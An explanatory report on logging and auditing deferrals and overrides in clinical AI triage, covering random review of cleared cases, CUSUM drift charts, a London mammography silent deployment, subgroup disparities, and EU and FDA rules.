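A hospital can work out how often nurses change a suggested urgency level only if it keeps the original suggestions. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) write in *A global log for medical AI* that there is no broadly adopted standard for recording each use of AI in clinical care. They propose one, MedLog, in which every run of a model creates a record with nine fields. These include the model's version, its inputs and outputs, the person or program that ran it and, where possible, what later happened to the patient.

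### What to log

To audit deferrals and overrides, a hospital needs six items for every case, including cases in which nothing seemed to happen.

| Item | What a hospital could overlook without it |
|---|---|
| First score, with the cut-off, model version and age of the inputs | A score that fell because the blood tests were old |
| Deferral and its reason | Patients the system could not score, who look the same as low-risk patients |
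| Default applied | Deferred patients whom nobody then assessed |
| Override, its direction, and who or what made it | Alerts that a second algorithm cancelled |
| Final action and its time | Referrals that came late or never happened |
| Later outcome | Disease in patients whom the system cleared |

Suppose 60 patients in an emergency department have sepsis. A model scores 50 of them above its alert threshold, but a second algorithm cancels 10 of those alerts, so nurses receive 40. If the log contains only the alerts that nurses saw, an auditor will find 20 missed patients and probably blame the model. The hospital might then lower the model's threshold, which would not help the 10 patients whose alerts the second algorithm cancelled.

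An intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, uses a model called BEACON to predict circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Alarms in that hour were about as common for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so the unit stopped sending them to doctors. That seems reasonable, but the unit can check the policy only if it keeps logging the withheld alarms and counts how many came before a real deterioration.

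In the same log, BEACON's average predicted risk for patients who went on to have circulatory failure within eight hours fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last blood test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. This is a more dangerous problem, because a doctor could easily mistake the falling score for a sign of recovery. Tests on stored data had found only a minor effect, but they left out the times when key measurements were missing. COMPOSER's rejection module should prevent some errors of this kind, though its log would need to record which patients it rejected and why.

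The reason for an override also matters. In Ho Chi Minh City, MedLog recorded how staff responded to alerts from a model that predicts worsening tetanus. Staff were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe disease, even though they more often judged those alerts to be correct. They may already have known how ill these patients were. A log that contained only "ignored" would make these cases look like failures to respond.

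If a language model helps make the decision, the hospital should log every answer the model gives, including repeated answers to the same question. In a trial of automated sepsis reporting in San Diego, repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. COMPOSER-LLM uses the majority answer, so a log of that answer alone would not show how often the vote was two to one.

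Software also can't log cases it never receives. In GEMINI, for example, an IT fault kept some women's images from reaching the software. The hospital should therefore regularly compare the log with its own patient list.

### Random review of cleared cases

A complete log still leaves verification bias, which clinicians can reduce by reviewing a random sample of the cases that the system cleared.

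*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends such reviews for AI "judges", models that grade the output of other AI systems. The advice applies equally well to triage. Reviewers should not know what the system decided, because its answer can mislead them. The paper cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A hospital could also mix some flagged cases into the sample, so that reviewers cannot assume the system cleared everything they see.

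The number of cases to review depends on the miss rate that the hospital wants to rule out. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A hospital that finds no misses in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a miss rate above 1 in 5,000, it needs about 15,000 cases. If it finds any misses, it needs more:

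| Misses found | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate | Cases needed to rule out more than 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 23,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 31,500 |

Even a system with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, half the limit, would usually fail this test, because a sample of 15,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no misses. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every miss. If they catch 80%, a hospital needs to review about 18,750 cases and find no misses.

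Whether this is practical depends on how long each review takes. Reviewing 15,000 cases would take 67 hours at 16 seconds each, the reading time for mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM. It would take 2,500 hours if reading an emergency patient's record takes ten minutes. A department that clears 200 patients a week would need 75 weeks to collect enough cases, so smaller hospitals may have to pool their reviews or accept a weaker guarantee.

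Reviewing mostly cases near the cut-off saves time because misses are more likely there, but it can leave the total number of misses uncertain. Suppose the system clears 2,000 patients with scores near the cut-off and 18,000 with very low scores. Reviewers check 1,000 of the first group and find 5 misses, which implies about 10 in the whole group. They check 900 of the second group and find none. By the rule of three, the miss rate in the second group could still be as high as 1 in 300, or 60 missed patients. Targeted reviews are a good way to find mistakes to learn from, but hospitals should analyse them separately from the random sample, as Abou Mrad and colleagues argue.

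### Outcomes that appear years later

Reviewers can't find a cancer that is not yet visible. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored images from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. Within 39 months, 2,001 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screening had found 876 of these cancers, 336 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 789.

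The software's measured sensitivity depended heavily on the length of follow-up. It was 91.3% if only the 876 cancers found at screening counted, and 54.1% if all 2,001 did. A hospital that used only its own screening results would have reported the higher figure. The software still did better than the first human reader, whose sensitivity over the full period was 43.7%.

Local records may also omit interval cancers, because another hospital may have diagnosed them. Kelly and colleagues found such gaps in the services' databases and had to add known interval cancers to match the rates in a national system. A hospital therefore needs to link its log to a cancer registry or, for sepsis and chest pain, to records of deaths and of admissions to other hospitals. The log needs a patient identifier to make these links.

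Linkage does not solve the problem of patients who never return. Kelly and colleagues replaced most women who had no later screen with women who had one, and acknowledge that this may have excluded some underserved women from the study.

### A simple control chart

A system may have been performing badly for years by the time these outcomes are available. Its performance can drift because the patients, equipment or staff have changed, even if the software has not. A hospital can watch for drift by tracking measures that are available immediately, such as the share of cases deferred, cleared or overridden.

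Checking a measure every week raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 52 weekly checks have a 93% chance of producing at least one. Sequential monitoring methods account for repeated checks. A common one is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes as adding up small deviations from an expected value until the total passes a threshold.

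Suppose a screening service expects software to recommend recall for 1 percentage point more women than the first reader does. It ignores deviations of up to 1 more point, so each week it subtracts 2 from the observed gap and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero:

total = max(0, previous total + this week's gap − 2)

The service investigates if the total exceeds 5.

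| Week | Gap (percentage points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm because the gap stayed slightly too large for four weeks in a row. No single week looks alarming, and a rule that flagged only gaps above 4 points would have missed the change.

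A lower threshold would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three thresholds for a chart of performance gaps between patients with different kinds of health insurance, but recommends none of them as a default. It advises hospitals to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then set the threshold using their own data from a stable period.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to switch the system off. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that disabling a system that directs urgent cases may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should check beforehand that its fallback works.

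### Google's mammography software in London

After the tests on stored images, Kelly and colleagues ran the software silently at 12 screening sites in London. It analysed 9,266 examinations between November 2023 and February 2024 without affecting anyone's care. The team had chosen its thresholds using older data, mostly from around 2016.

After about two weeks, the software was recommending recall far more often than the first human readers. The team raised the thresholds and continued.

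| | Service 1: software / first reader | Service 2: software / first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, original thresholds | 11.3% / 3.8% | 12.3% / 5.3% |
| Recall rate, new thresholds | 6.7% / 4.7% | 10.0% / 4.7% |

The team wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met this target with the new threshold, but service 2 was still 5.3 points above. One adjustment was not enough, so a service that uses such software should expect to repeat the process.

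The original gaps were 7.5 and 7.0 points. If the first weeks were typical, the chart above would have raised an alarm at both services by the second week. Staff would probably notice such a large shift without a control chart, but they might need one to detect a gradual shift.

The software could still tell suspicious mammograms from normal ones as well as before, scoring 0.98 on both the old and new images on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it generally gave the new images higher suspicion scores, so thresholds that suited the old images were too low for the new ones. One likely cause was a newer model of X-ray machine. In the stored data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that model, compared with 6.3% on an older machine from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, which widened the gap between them and the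 software.

The silent period prevented considerable disruption. With the original thresholds, the software would have recommended recall for about 440 of the first 3,678 women, while the first readers recommended it for about 175. If the software had been the second reader, many of the extra cases would have gone to arbitration.

The team used recall rates because it did not yet know which women had cancer. This was sensible, but a recall rate can't show whether a new threshold is safe. Raising the threshold never increases recalls, but it may also miss some cancers, as GEMINI's stricter threshold would have. Only 73 women had a cancer diagnosed during the screening episode, and follow-up lasted three months, so the team could not tell from the deployment how many cancers the adjustment would have missed.

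### Comparing groups of patients

An overall chart can look stable while one group of patients does badly. The hospital should therefore compare deferral rates, waits and final errors between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients deferred | 10% | 30% |
| Median wait after deferral | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Ill patients the software decided | 80 | 50 |
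| Missed by the software | 4 (5%) | 2 (4%) |
| Ill patients deferred | 20 | 50 |
| Missed by clinicians | 2 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| All ill patients missed | 6% | 12% |

An audit of the software's own decisions would find it slightly more accurate for group B. But the whole pathway misses twice as many ill patients in group B, because it sends more of them to clinicians, who miss a larger share. The clinicians may be biased against this group, or its cases may be harder. The clinicians' readings of similar patients from before the hospital introduced the software would help distinguish these explanations.

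Unequal deferral rates are likely in practice. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, so deferring uncertain cases can widen gaps in accuracy. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that this kind of deferral falls unevenly on small groups. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that existing fairness benchmarks for medical imaging do not cover deferral or clinicians' workload, so a hospital can't assume that earlier testing has dealt with the problem.

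Comparing errors takes far more data than comparing deferral rates. About 700 patients per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between deferral rates of 10% and 15%. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing sensitivity in breast screening requires 150–200 cancers found at screening in each group, which they equate with 10,000–15,000 examinations. At the detection rate in their own stored data, finding that many cancers would take 20,000–26,000 examinations. Their two-month deployment was much too small for this comparison, and some NHS sites had incomplete ethnicity records.

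Small groups also produce false alarms. In Bern, BEACON was worse at ranking women's risk of circulatory failure than men's (0.81 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect). A CUSUM chart of the gap briefly crossed its warning threshold in February 2026. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably reflected small numbers, since only 64 of the 212 patients were women. The overall gap is still worth investigating.

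An audit can miss disparities if it compares patients only by age, sex and ethnicity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found larger performance gaps in groups identified by an algorithm than in standard demographic groups. Equipment and time of day are simple groupings to check first. In New York, Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts missed appointments. In the evening, when only 0.07% of appointments took place, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their appointment, but 58.5% did. A clinic that relies on deferred patients to attend a later appointment could overlook a similar problem.

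### From algorithmic bias to human bias

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that clinicians see, which may affect how they judge those cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two steps.

One study tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred 38–48% of those with a pneumothorax. This may be good for patients, because people with a rare and serious condition are more likely to get a human reading. But it also means clinicians see a different mix of cases from the one they are used to.

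The researchers then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each, while others saw 90% of one type. Participants did worse on whichever type was more common. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when the types were balanced, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times. In the unbalanced groups, participants were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. If clinicians react the same way, a doctor whose deferred patients are nearly all ill might start to clear some of the ill ones. The software's uncertainty about a type of patient would then lead to human mistakes about that type.

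This is weak evidence about medicine because the participants were not clinicians, received no feedback and had little at stake. The study also did not test for bias between groups of patients, such as men and women. Even its X-ray results do not produce the 90% imbalance of the galaxy experiment. If the test X-rays had the same mix as the training data, a pneumothorax would appear in about 12–16% of deferred X-rays, which is more balanced than before deferral. Earlier research on searching for rare targets, including in mammography, found that people make the opposite error and miss the uncommon type.

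A hospital can still check for both errors by comparing clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases when many recent patients were ill with their accuracy when few were. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest telling users that the deferred cases may be unbalanced.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the log described above. It classes much medical AI as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, but it does not list deferrals or overrides.

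These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that the amendment moved the deadline for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III must comply by 2 December 2027. That annex includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so some triage software may face the earlier deadline.

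The amended rules allow the European Commission to limit duties under the Act where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, so the logging requirement for devices could still change. They also allow hospitals that use high-risk AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. This gives hospitals a legal basis for comparing groups, provided they apply safeguards.

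In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. Sepsis alerts probably don't either, because the FDA holds that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. The guidance does not specify what a hospital must log.

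Under DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard for early clinical evaluation, researchers should report how far users agreed with a system and why they departed from its recommendations. This is override data, but it covers only the study period. Noori and colleagues point out that DECIDE-AI and similar standards, such as STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials, do not cover continuous monitoring of individual cases once a system is in ordinary use.
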